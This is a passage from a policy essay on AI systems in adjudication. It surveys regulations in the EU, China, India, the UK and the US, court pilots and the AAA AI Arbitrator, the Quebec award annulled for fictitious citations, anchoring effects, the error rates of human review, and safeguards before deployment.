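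The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples of what counts as assistance. A program is high-risk if it drafts decisions in small claims or reads the facts of a case and suggests precedents, but not if it only searches a database by keyword. A system that transcribes hearings is not high-risk either, though it may be if it also summarises the main arguments. The guidelines treat binding arbitration like court proceedings. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that human involvement doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, so a supplier can't avoid the rules by saying that a judge signs every draft.

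Some of these distinctions are debatable. The Commission considers a tool that builds a chronology from the evidence not to be high-risk, because it only organises material. But in the builder's case, a chronology that left out the homeowner's text message could do as much harm as a bad draft judgment. The Commission is more careful about software that assigns cases to judges. It treats this as clerical work when the software considers workload and holidays, but notes that the answer could differ if the software also assesses whether the court has jurisdiction. D'Amato would have begun with questions like jurisdiction.

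### China, India and the guidance to judges

China has the plainest prohibition. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion barring AI from deciding a case in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use its output only for reference, and they remain responsible for the decision. But the court also encouraged software that warns when a judgment departs from those in similar cases. Judges who have to explain each warning to their superiors might find it safer to rule in a way that avoids one, though the decision would still formally be theirs.

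In India, the High Court of Kerala adopted a policy for the state's district courts in July 2025 that forbids judges to use AI to arrive at findings, relief, orders or judgments. This bans AI decisions and also some assistance that the EU would permit under supervision. A June 2026 speech by N. Kotiswar Singh, a judge of India's Supreme Court, carries weight but is not binding. He argued that AI should assist judges and not replace them, as reported in LiveLaw's *AI Should Assist Judges, Not Replace Human Decision-Making* (2026).

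UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts and tribunals call for human oversight and human decision-making, but they are not binding. The senior judiciary of England and Wales first issued guidance on AI in December 2023 and has revised it since. Under that guidance, judges are personally responsible for whatever they produce in their own name. The guidance covers the use of AI to assist judges and assumes that a human decides the case.

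The United States has no single rule on using AI in judging. In interim guidance from July 2025, the administrative office of the federal courts cautioned judges against delegating core functions to AI, including deciding cases. That guidance is advisory, and state courts make their own rules, such as Wisconsin's limits on risk scores in the *Loomis* case. The US Constitution is a more serious obstacle because it gives the federal judicial power to courts whose judges hold office "during good Behaviour".

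Nearly all of these texts place responsibility on a human judge, but none of them makes it easy to find out whether that judge decided the case.

### A judge accused of leaving the decision to AI

T. Matthew Phillips, a party to family law proceedings in a Nevada state court, sued the judge, Mari Parlade, in federal court. He alleged that she had "relied wholly on artificial intelligence" to issue a ruling, without any thought of her own.

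American judges have absolute immunity from civil liability for what they do as judges, even if they act maliciously or exceed their authority. There are two exceptions, and Phillips argued that both applied:

1. Immunity doesn't cover acts that aren't judicial. Phillips said that a judge who hands over the whole decision hasn't performed a judicial act.
2. It doesn't cover acts in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction". Phillips said that this described any ruling by a judge who had delegated all of her decision-making.

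Judge Gloria Navarro rejected both arguments on 12 August 2026. Volokh quotes the main passages of her opinion in Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial Immunity* (2026). To decide whether an act is judicial, courts consider whether it is a normal judicial function, whether it happened in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute centred on a case before the judge, and whether it arose from dealing with the judge in an official capacity. Navarro reasoned that issuing a ruling is "clearly a normal judicial function", that the dispute was about Phillips's own case, and that he hadn't alleged that anything happened outside chambers. He had also cited no authority for his position on jurisdiction. She dismissed the claim with prejudice, so he can't bring it again.

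The decision does not establish that Parlade used AI, because Navarro only had to decide whether Phillips could sue if his allegation were true. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI*, adds that no fact in the decision supports the allegation that she relied on AI at all. Phillips, a lawyer, also had a poor record in similar suits. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), a magistrate judge counted at least ten federal cases he had filed over alleged misconduct connected with the state courts, and he had won none of the earlier ones.

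Navarro also did not hold that a ruling written entirely by AI would be valid. Her test depends on what kind of act the judge performed and hardly at all on how the judge performed it. It resembles the output test in that respect, but it determines only whether a litigant can sue the judge personally, so citing the case as permission for AI judges is a misreading.

American courts have granted judges immunity even for seriously harmful decisions. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court protected a judge who had approved a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter, without a hearing and without the girl's knowledge. The immunity does not cover acts outside the judicial role. Reason's *Michigan judge can be sued for livestreaming a mock hearing of teen* (2026) reports that a federal appeal court refused immunity to Kenneth King, a judge who had put a girl through a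 mock hearing because she fell asleep on a field trip.

Phillips still had the remedies that Volokh lists. He could appeal within the state courts or ask a higher state court for a writ such as mandamus, which orders an official to perform a duty. He could also raise the matter in disciplinary proceedings. An appeal is the most useful remedy for a litigant because it can change the result. But a party who wants to argue that nobody considered the case needs evidence, and judges don't normally have to disclose how they deliberated. A court that lets its judges use AI should log the judges' prompts, the system's output and any changes the judges made to it, and let an appeal court inspect the log when a party has good grounds for suspicion.

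### Who pays for a wrong ruling

Judges have immunity so that they can decide cases without fearing lawsuits from the losing parties. If a state made an AI system a judge, its developer would probably ask for immunity too. The system doesn't fear lawsuits, so immunity would protect only the people responsible for it.

It seems more sensible to give the developer of an AI judge partial immunity than complete immunity. The law would bar claims that a ruling was simply wrong, which belong on appeal, but keep the developer liable for defects it should have found in testing. The developer needs some protection because about half of all parties to a lawsuit lose, and no company would supply a system if each of them could sue it. But it has less need than a human judge for protection from pressure in a particular case, because it makes most of its choices long before it knows who the parties will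 be. Complete immunity would also remove one of its main reasons to look for errors.

Existing liability law may not make anyone answer for an AI judge's errors. Mealey's *OpenAI, Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney's AI-Disciplinary Referral* (2026) reports on a lawyer who sued after court officials referred her for discipline over AI-generated errors in a brief. The judge held that the officials were immune and declined to hear her product liability claims against OpenAI, without ruling on their merits. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product, but it covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data. If a faulty system orders a homeowner to pay £4,800, the directive doesn't cover the loss because it is purely financial.

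A legislature that authorises an AI judge should therefore decide in advance who compensates people for errors that an appeal comes too late to repair. The state is the obvious candidate because it chose the system, can spread the cost, and can recover the money from the developer under the contract. If the receipts error from the earlier example were discovered after three years, 500 claimants could apply to a single state fund without each having to prove what went wrong inside a model.

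### One developer behind every ruling

Changing a model that decides all of a court's cases affects every one of them, whereas bribing one of a hundred judges affects about one case in a hundred. Changing the model may also be legal. For example, a developer might train a new version to be more sceptical of consumers' complaints because business customers found the old one naive, without thinking about courts at all.

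A developer that releases a new model can replace the equivalent of an entire bench of judges at once. Human judiciaries change much more slowly. Joe Biden appointed 235 life-tenured federal judges in four years, to a bench of roughly 870. Earlier presidents with different views had appointed the others, many of whom served for decades.

Some of the developer's choices can't be neutral. Posner and Saran ask whether developers should train AI to follow "formal law" or the "law in action", meaning law as judges apply it in practice, with allowances for justice and policy. The choice matters because, in their experiments, the two approaches would have produced different damages for Beatrice Parker. Either answer is a theory of judging, so a company that picks one is deciding, for a whole country, a question that judges and legal philosophers still dispute.

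A developer may also have an interest in the outcome. OpenAI was a defendant in the lawyer's case, so no system built on an OpenAI model should have decided it. When a human judge owns shares in a party, the court gives the case to a colleague. A court with only one AI judge couldn't do this, so it needs human judges, or a model from an unconnected supplier, for cases involving the developer, its large investors or its main competitors.

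The court can prevent the developer from interfering in pending cases by running a fixed copy of the model on its own computers, where the developer can't alter it or see the case files. The copy still contains whatever the developer trained into the model beforehand, which the court can discover only by testing.

### Judges whom voters cannot choose

Posner and Saran also doubt that citizens would accept a judge whom they cannot influence through appointments. American voters elect many state judges directly and know that the presidents and governors they elect will appoint most of the others. A party that dislikes the courts' direction can try to win elections and appoint different judges. With an AI judge, voters would lose this influence unless the law gave them another way to exercise it.

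The doubt is strongest in the United States. In England and Wales, an independent commission has selected judges since 2006, and ministers have very little say. In Germany, as in much of continental Europe, many judges enter the profession soon after their legal training and work their way up. Voters there have hardly any influence over who hears their cases, and most seem to tolerate it. Perhaps citizens need assurance that judges answer to the law, and that elected legislators can change it, more than they need to help choose judges.

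Defenders of AI judges can reply that public ownership, audits and legislation would provide this kind of control, in some ways better than appointments do. A president who appoints a judge is guessing how she will rule for the next thirty years. A legislature could test a system on a thousand cases before appointing it, publish the results, and limit the appointment to one version for five years. Legislation would also change rulings faster. If a system follows the law as strictly as GPT-5 did in the car accident case, it would apply an amended statute the next day, and nobody would have to persuade hundreds of judges who preferred the old rule.

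Each of these has a weakness. Legislation controls a system well where the law consists of clear rules, but a legislature can't specify in advance how to weigh one honest repair estimate against another, and the developer has the most influence over judgments like that. Auditors find only what they test for. Public ownership may replace the developer's influence with the government's. The state is a party to every prosecution and tax appeal, and to most immigration cases. A justice ministry that owned the model could adjust it after the government lost a series of cases, perhaps describing the change as a routine update.

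A publicly owned system would therefore need the same separation from ministers and legislators that protects human judges. An independent judicial council could control the model and its instructions, and publish every change before it takes effect. Legislators could still change the law for everyone and decide which disputes the system may hear, but neither they nor ministers would have access to the system while a case was pending. The council would answer to the public only indirectly, much as English judges do. But an American state that elects its judges would be taking away its voters' power to choose who judges them, and should probably ask voters first.

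## Choose the disputes and the human review

Whoever controls the system still has to decide which disputes it will handle and what a human will do in each. From least to most delegation, a court can use AI for research, have it draft rulings for a judge, let it decide unless a party asks for a human, or make its decision final.

### Research help

A judge who uses AI only for research still reads the arguments, forms a view and writes the ruling. Some of the AI's mistakes are also easy to catch, because anyone can look up whether a precedent exists. The court in Riverside County, California, is trying this arrangement, according to CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026). It has a $10,000 agreement to test Learned Hand, a program that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Seven of the court's civil and probate attorneys have access, and they mainly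 use it to draft research memos, not rulings.

An omission is harder to notice than an invented case. A memo on defective building work might cite five real precedents and leave out the recent one that overruled them. A court can measure omissions by having an attorney research the same question without the program, then counting what each memo missed.

### A draft for the judge

Drafts save more work, especially where judgments are similar. The local court in Frankfurt handles thousands of claims a year from airline passengers, and EU law fixes the compensation by the length of the flight. The court and IBM developed a prototype called Frauke that picks out details such as the flight number and the delay from the parties' filings. It then offers passages from earlier judgments for the judge to assemble into a ruling. Frauke mostly saves typing, and the judge decides who wins.

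In 2023, Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which runs the island's courts, announced a more ambitious tool that would draft judgments in drink-driving cases and in cases against people who had helped fraudsters, for example by lending them a bank account. These cases are repetitive too, but a mistake can send someone to prison. If such a tool works mainly from the prosecutor's indictment, the judge also starts with one side's account of what happened.

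In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court began its own pilot of Learned Hand, under a contract worth about $314,000. David Slayton, the court's executive officer, told CalMatters that six judges and their research attorneys were using it, mainly to research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. Californian judges often release these provisional decisions before a hearing so that the lawyers can argue about them.

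It is unclear whether the program has been used on live cases. A spokesperson said that the court tests it on motions that judges have already decided, and that the court is months or even years from putting such a tool into use. But the contract permits testing on live cases, and the court wouldn't say whether any parties know that it is testing the program on their cases. The court's policy requires disclosure only when generative AI has written an entire document, so a judge who rewrote one paragraph of an AI draft apparently wouldn't have to disclose that AI wrote the rest.

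The contract also sets out a path to criminal, family and probate cases, including motions to suppress evidence and petitions from people who want their convictions reviewed. The county's chief prosecutor, Nathan Hochman, called these "two incredibly important motions" and didn't want to risk a mistake by AI in a criminal case. One judge, who spoke anonymously, feared that courts would use the program's analysis as a reference point and "get stuck to that initial analysis".

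In *Keep humans on the bench*, Kralik (2026) asks why a court should pay a private company to test the company's product. He thinks that judges who use such a program should have to tell the parties, that no judge should have to use one, and that lawyers should be able to use the same program to check the judge's work. He would also end public funding for these programs and hire more judges.

Testing on decided motions is a sensible way to begin, provided the people who grade the drafts don't know how the judge ruled. The court says it holds the program to the standards it sets for law clerks, such as accurate research and sound analysis. The court has not said what score would be good enough for a criminal case, and by May 2026 the company had not published any results from its own accuracy and bias tests.

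### The AI Arbitrator

Private arbitration has gone further. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers arbitrations, announced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). It had trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards and on expert-labelled examples, according to its *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). Law360 (2025) puts the number of training cases at about 1,400, all decided on documents alone.

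Past awards have the same weakness as the data for D'Amato's regression, because they record what arbitrators decided, right or wrong. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns that if arbitrators regularly favoured certain clauses or industry practices, the system may do so too. Awards are often confidential, so outsiders can't easily check for such patterns.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its web page, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, describe the procedure:

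1. The claimant files online and pays $2,500. The other party has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the claimant gets the fee back, and the dispute goes to ordinary arbitration if the contract requires that.
2. The parties take turns to file arguments and evidence, with ten business days for each round. The AI system summarises their claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties correct the summaries.
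3. The system writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues, and the parties comment on it.
4. It analyses the key issues for a human arbitrator, who can edit the list of issues and give feedback on the analysis. It then drafts an award.
5. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft, and signs it. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

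The second and third steps improve on many human hearings because a party who thinks her case has been misunderstood can say so before anyone has decided, when usually she could do so only on appeal. However, the parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award. If the system summarises a clause about delays correctly and then misapplies it, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake. After the award, a party can ask the arbitrator to correct slips such as a wrong sum, but not to reconsider the decision.

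The AI system also selects an arbitrator from the association's list to review its work. Either party can object to the arbitrator for bias or lack of diligence, but an examiner would still want to know whether the system tends to select arbitrators who rarely change its drafts.

The association promises "100% Human Judgment" on its web page, but under the rules the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI. Both descriptions could be accurate if the arbitrator reads the evidence and thinks the case through afresh. However, the saving from using the AI shrinks as the arbitrator does more of this work.

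### Savings without awards

The association says the process is 20–25% faster and 35–45% cheaper than ordinary documents-only arbitration. It calls these early results without giving the number of cases. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the system had not produced any awards by March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. The association had been advertising the savings since the previous autumn, so at that stage the figures can only have been estimates or test results.

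The figures are also inconsistent with each other. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports the association's claim that cases will take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a cut of 40–50%. But if both parties use all the time the rules allow, a case without a counterclaim takes 45 business days, or nine weeks, not counting the period for commenting on the summaries. To finish in 30 days, the parties would have to file much faster than the rules require.

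The association also sells a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same technology to predict from one party's submission how an arbitrator might see the case. It could persuade people with weak claims to settle. It could also let a company rehearse its argument in private until it finds the wording that wins, as Choi warned. The association should limit how often a party can run the simulator on a dispute, or test whether practicing with it helps parties win.

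The choice of disputes is the best part of the design. Construction claims decided on documents are fairly standardised, and the association had a large set of them to train on. Law360 notes that few other kinds of dispute offer such a set. According to the law firm Dechert, the association calls the tool "not suitable" at present for disputes with live witnesses or complex facts. The builder's claim for the extra £800 is about construction, but it would be a poor fit because it depends on the doorstep conversation and is worth less than the filing fee.

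### An arbitrator who didn't check

Human reviewers can fail to check even that the cited authorities exist. In August 2025 Michel Jeanniot, sole arbitrator in a Quebec dispute, dismissed a claim for about 1.2 million Canadian dollars because the claimants had missed a 90-day deadline. Every legal authority in the award was fictitious. The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award in April 2026. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported case of its kind.

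Jeanniot told a trade journal that he had reached the decision and drafted the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. The court still found that he had improperly delegated his power to decide, because the invented authorities were the only legal support for his reasoning. If his account is true, the AI didn't choose the winner. But nobody reading the award could have known that, and the parties were entitled to legal reasons that someone had verified.

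The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains that a court can uphold an award if the false citations are minor or the arbitrator has checked the sources. Checking citations is the easy part of a review, and a reviewer who does it perfectly can still accept a draft that gives a real precedent too much weight.

### Anchoring on a draft

Psychologists call the kind of getting stuck that the anonymous judge feared "anchoring", which means starting from a number or opinion and then adjusting too little. In a 2006 experiment by Birte Englich and colleagues, German legal professionals threw dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. The experimenters had loaded the dice to total either 3 or 9. Those who threw 3 proposed about five months on average, and those who threw 9 proposed about eight.

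Chris Guthrie and colleagues found a similar effect among 167 American magistrate judges in 2001. The judges decided how much to award a badly injured man. Some first had to rule on a motion based on the plainly false claim that his case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, while the judges who never saw the motion awarded $1,249,000.

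Neither experiment used an AI draft, so the comparison isn't exact. A draft contains reasons, so a judge *should* move towards a good one, but the danger is that she will move just as far towards a bad one. Judges in the Utah trial usually imposed cash bail even when the risk score favoured release, which suggests that judges can resist a machine's advice. Kralik also recalls throwing out memos by human research attorneys because he "didn't need a third bad brief". But ignoring a score takes no effort, whereas a judge who rejects a draft has to write another one, often with forty more files waiting.

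A court can reduce anchoring by having the judge read the main evidence and record a provisional result before opening the draft. This saves less time, but the judge still doesn't have to write the ruling from scratch. If the provisional result differs from the draft's, the court also learns that the case needs more thought.

### When review makes things worse

Even reviewers who aren't anchored can introduce errors into correct drafts. Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 rulings and 50 are wrong. The reviewers correct some of the 50, but they also wrongly change 2% of the 950 correct ones, which adds 19 mistakes.

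| | Reviewers correct 60% of bad drafts | Reviewers correct 20% of bad drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts that remain | 20 | 40 |
| Good drafts they spoil | 19 | 19 |
| Errors after review | 39 | 59 |

Attentive reviewers reduce the errors from 50 to 39. Inattentive ones increase them to 59, so the court would have made fewer mistakes by issuing the drafts unread. In general, if a share e of the drafts is wrong, and reviewers correct a share c of the bad drafts and spoil a share h of the good ones, review reduces errors only when

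c > h(1 − e)/e

Here that is 0.02 × 0.95/0.05, or 38%. The threshold rises as the system improves. If only 10 drafts in 1,000 were wrong and reviewers still spoiled 2% of the rest, they would add about 20 errors, so review would do harm even if they caught all 10.

A court may still have reasons to keep human review once its system gets good. Reviewers might learn to leave good drafts alone, and a second judge could confirm any change of winner before it takes effect. Some errors also do more harm than others, so a reviewer who misses small mistakes in costs may be worth having if they stop one family from wrongly losing its home. In most places, the law also requires a human decision, whether or not review reduces errors.

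The court needs to measure both how often reviewers catch bad drafts and how often they spoil good ones. It can mix drafts containing deliberate mistakes into the reviewers' ordinary work and count how many they catch, removing those drafts before anyone issues them. A small trial won't be enough. If reviewers catch 45 of 100 planted mistakes, their true rate could easily be anywhere from 35% to 55%, so it might still be below the 38% they need. How often they spoil good drafts matters even more. If they spoil 1% of good drafts, they need to catch only 19% of the bad ones, but if they spoil 5%, they need to catch 95%.

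Planted mistakes also show whether judges are still reading the drafts. This fixes a weakness in Volokh's plan to promote a drafting system once judges almost never change its work, since judges might leave drafts alone either because the drafts are good or because they have stopped reading them.

### A right to a human

A court can save more of its judges' time if the AI system decides first and a human judge hears a case only when someone asks. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat suggests trying this in minor cases, provided everyone consents and can appeal to a human judge. He was about to contest a traffic ticket from months earlier and would gladly have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot".

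The arrangement works well for someone like Lat, a legal commentator who would know how to appeal. Suppose the system decides 1,000 cases and makes 50 mistakes, and 40% of the people who wrongly lose ask for a human. At least 30 mistakes then stand. They will probably fall on people who didn't understand the letter, couldn't take another day off work or assumed that a computer must be right. A low number of requests is therefore weak evidence that the rulings are good. Mystal (2026), in *What Happens When "Your Honor" Is a Robot?*, passes on reports that 98% of AI rulings in China are not appealed. Those rulings could be excellent, or appealing could be more trouble than it is worth. It is also unclear what the rulings were, since China's highest court forbids AI to decide in a judge's place.

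Mystal also repeats a claim that has circulated since *Wired* reported in 2019 that Estonia was planning a "robot judge" for claims under €7,000. Estonia never built one. Its justice ministry said in 2022 that no such project had existed and that it was looking at automating steps in court procedure, such as payment orders. A creditor can apply for a payment order when a debt seems undisputed. If the debtor objects, the case can go to an ordinary court. Software that issues these orders isn't adjudicating in any full sense, because it doesn't apply law to disputed facts. But the procedure offers a model for the right to a human, because the debtor needs only to object, without proving that the software was wrong.

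A human rehearing should also start from the original file. Having the judge start with the AI ruling and look for errors in it would reintroduce anchoring.

### A final decision, and whether the parties can agree to it

Having no human review is the cheapest and fastest arrangement, and it avoids the mistakes that reviewers add. But nobody would be there to notice a repeated error, such as the system treating every handwritten receipt as worthless. A public court would also need legislation to work this way, and almost no country has passed it. An arbitrator's power comes mostly from the parties, so in arbitration the law might let them give that power to a machine.

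French law allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator. American law is less clear on whether an AI can. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, which supports Broyde and Mei's view that willing parties may choose an AI arbitrator. But Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that an award is questionable if no human signs off on it. In the first case to raise a related issue, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a party accused his human arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute. A federal court dismissed his petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, so the question remains open.

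A new California act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), prohibits arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it should take effect on 1 January 2027 because it sets no starting date. Puri (2026) had predicted in *AI in ADR* that an earlier version would make the AI Arbitrator "virtually unusable" in the state. Legislators later removed some of the broadest wording, including a ban on delegating any task that could influence the decision, but kept the ban on delegating any part of the decision itself.

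A "preliminary decision" by AI looks very much like part of a decision. The association could answer that its arbitrators decide everything themselves and treat the draft as advice. Courts may also have to consider whether the federal act overrides the state act, a risk law professor David Horton raised about any categorical ban.

The bill is more lenient with judges than with arbitrators. CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) shows that it once required judges to disclose whether they, or anyone helping them, had relied on generative AI for a ruling. Legislators removed that requirement and instead told the state's Judicial Council to revisit its own standard. A party in Los Angeles may therefore have a stronger guarantee that a human will decide the case from an arbitrator than from a judge.

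The association expects to extend its system to consumer and employment disputes, where consent means less than between two construction companies with lawyers. At present, the other party can refuse the AI process after the claim arrives, even if the contract requires arbitration. They would lose that protection if companies could write the AI process into their standard terms. Consent also means little if the alternative is a year's wait. For the choice to be fair, the parties should make it after the dispute has begun, when they know what it is about, and should be able to choose a human decision at a similar price and speed.

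### Cheap justice or a second tier

The case for AI in small claims starts with people who now get no decision, such as a tenant who gives up on a deposit because a lawyer would cost more. Even if an AI judge made more mistakes than a human judge, it could serve them better than a court they will never use. Gorer makes a similar point about small businesses, which often can't use arbitration because it is too slow and expensive.

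Gorer also warns of a two-tier system, in which large claims get full human deliberation and small ones go to a machine. An £800 debt can matter more to a builder than £8 million does to a bank. Once the cheap tier exists, a government may find it easier to close courtrooms than to pay for them. Kralik would rather hire judges, and estimates that at least 100 more are needed.

To some extent, courts already have two tiers. Small claims courts use shorter hearings and simpler rules, and many people think that is a fair exchange for lower costs. Whether a second tier of AI decisions would be an improvement depends on what a particular court offers now. If people can already get a twenty-minute hearing within two months, they lose that hearing when an AI decision replaces it. If they wait two years or never file, even a second tier is an improvement, at least until the government agrees to pay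 for the first.

Cheaper claims will also attract more claimants, including companies that buy debts and sue to collect them. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2020 that in the American courts with available data, more than 70% of debt collection suits ended in default judgment, usually because the defendant never responded. A system that handles claims in seconds would let a debt buyer file 50,000 of them in a weekend. A court should have the system check that the debt exists and belongs to the claimant, even when nobody defends the case. The court should also count how many defendants take part.

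Frankfurt's flight claims are a good place to begin. They rarely depend on testimony, the court has thousands of old files for testing, and it can correct a mistake by ordering a payment. Decisions about prison, deportation or the care of a child should come last, if at all, because an appeal can't restore the time lost to a wrong decision.

### Before the first case

An examiner should settle these points in writing before a system handles any live dispute:

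1. Define the disputes it may handle by the evidence and law involved as well as the sum, and say who removes a case that turns out to depend on a witness.
2. Test the exact version on the court's own closed files, and publish the results. Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, recommends a secure environment that the judiciary itself controls, so that judges don't have to rely on a supplier's demonstration.
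3. Run the whole arrangement, with reviewers working at their normal speed, and compare its errors with those of judges alone and of the AI system alone.
4. Tell the parties about any AI summary, analysis or draft, including one that a judge has edited, and let them comment on it before the ruling.
5. Give people a simple way to reach a human, and check whether those without lawyers use it.
6. Require a fresh round of tests for each new kind of dispute. In an email that CalMatters obtained, Learned Hand's founder proposed starting with one common civil motion in Riverside and then to "expand quickly once we earn our stripes". Success with that motion would say little about a petition from someone on death row.

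The examiner should also decide in advance what will stop the system, because people who have paid for it and cleared a backlog with it will find reasons to carry on. One invented authority in a signed ruling is enough to suspend review by whoever signed it until the court knows how it got through. The court should suspend the system itself if:

- reviewers catch too few planted mistakes to make review worthwhile;
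- random audits find errors that fall mainly on one group, such as people who paid in cash;
- reviewers change fewer and fewer drafts while the audits find as many errors as before;
- the supplier changes the model without notice, or the court can't reconstruct how it reached a past ruling.

Suspending the system protects only future parties. The court should also use its records to find earlier cases that the same fault may have affected, and reopen them without waiting for the losing parties to ask.
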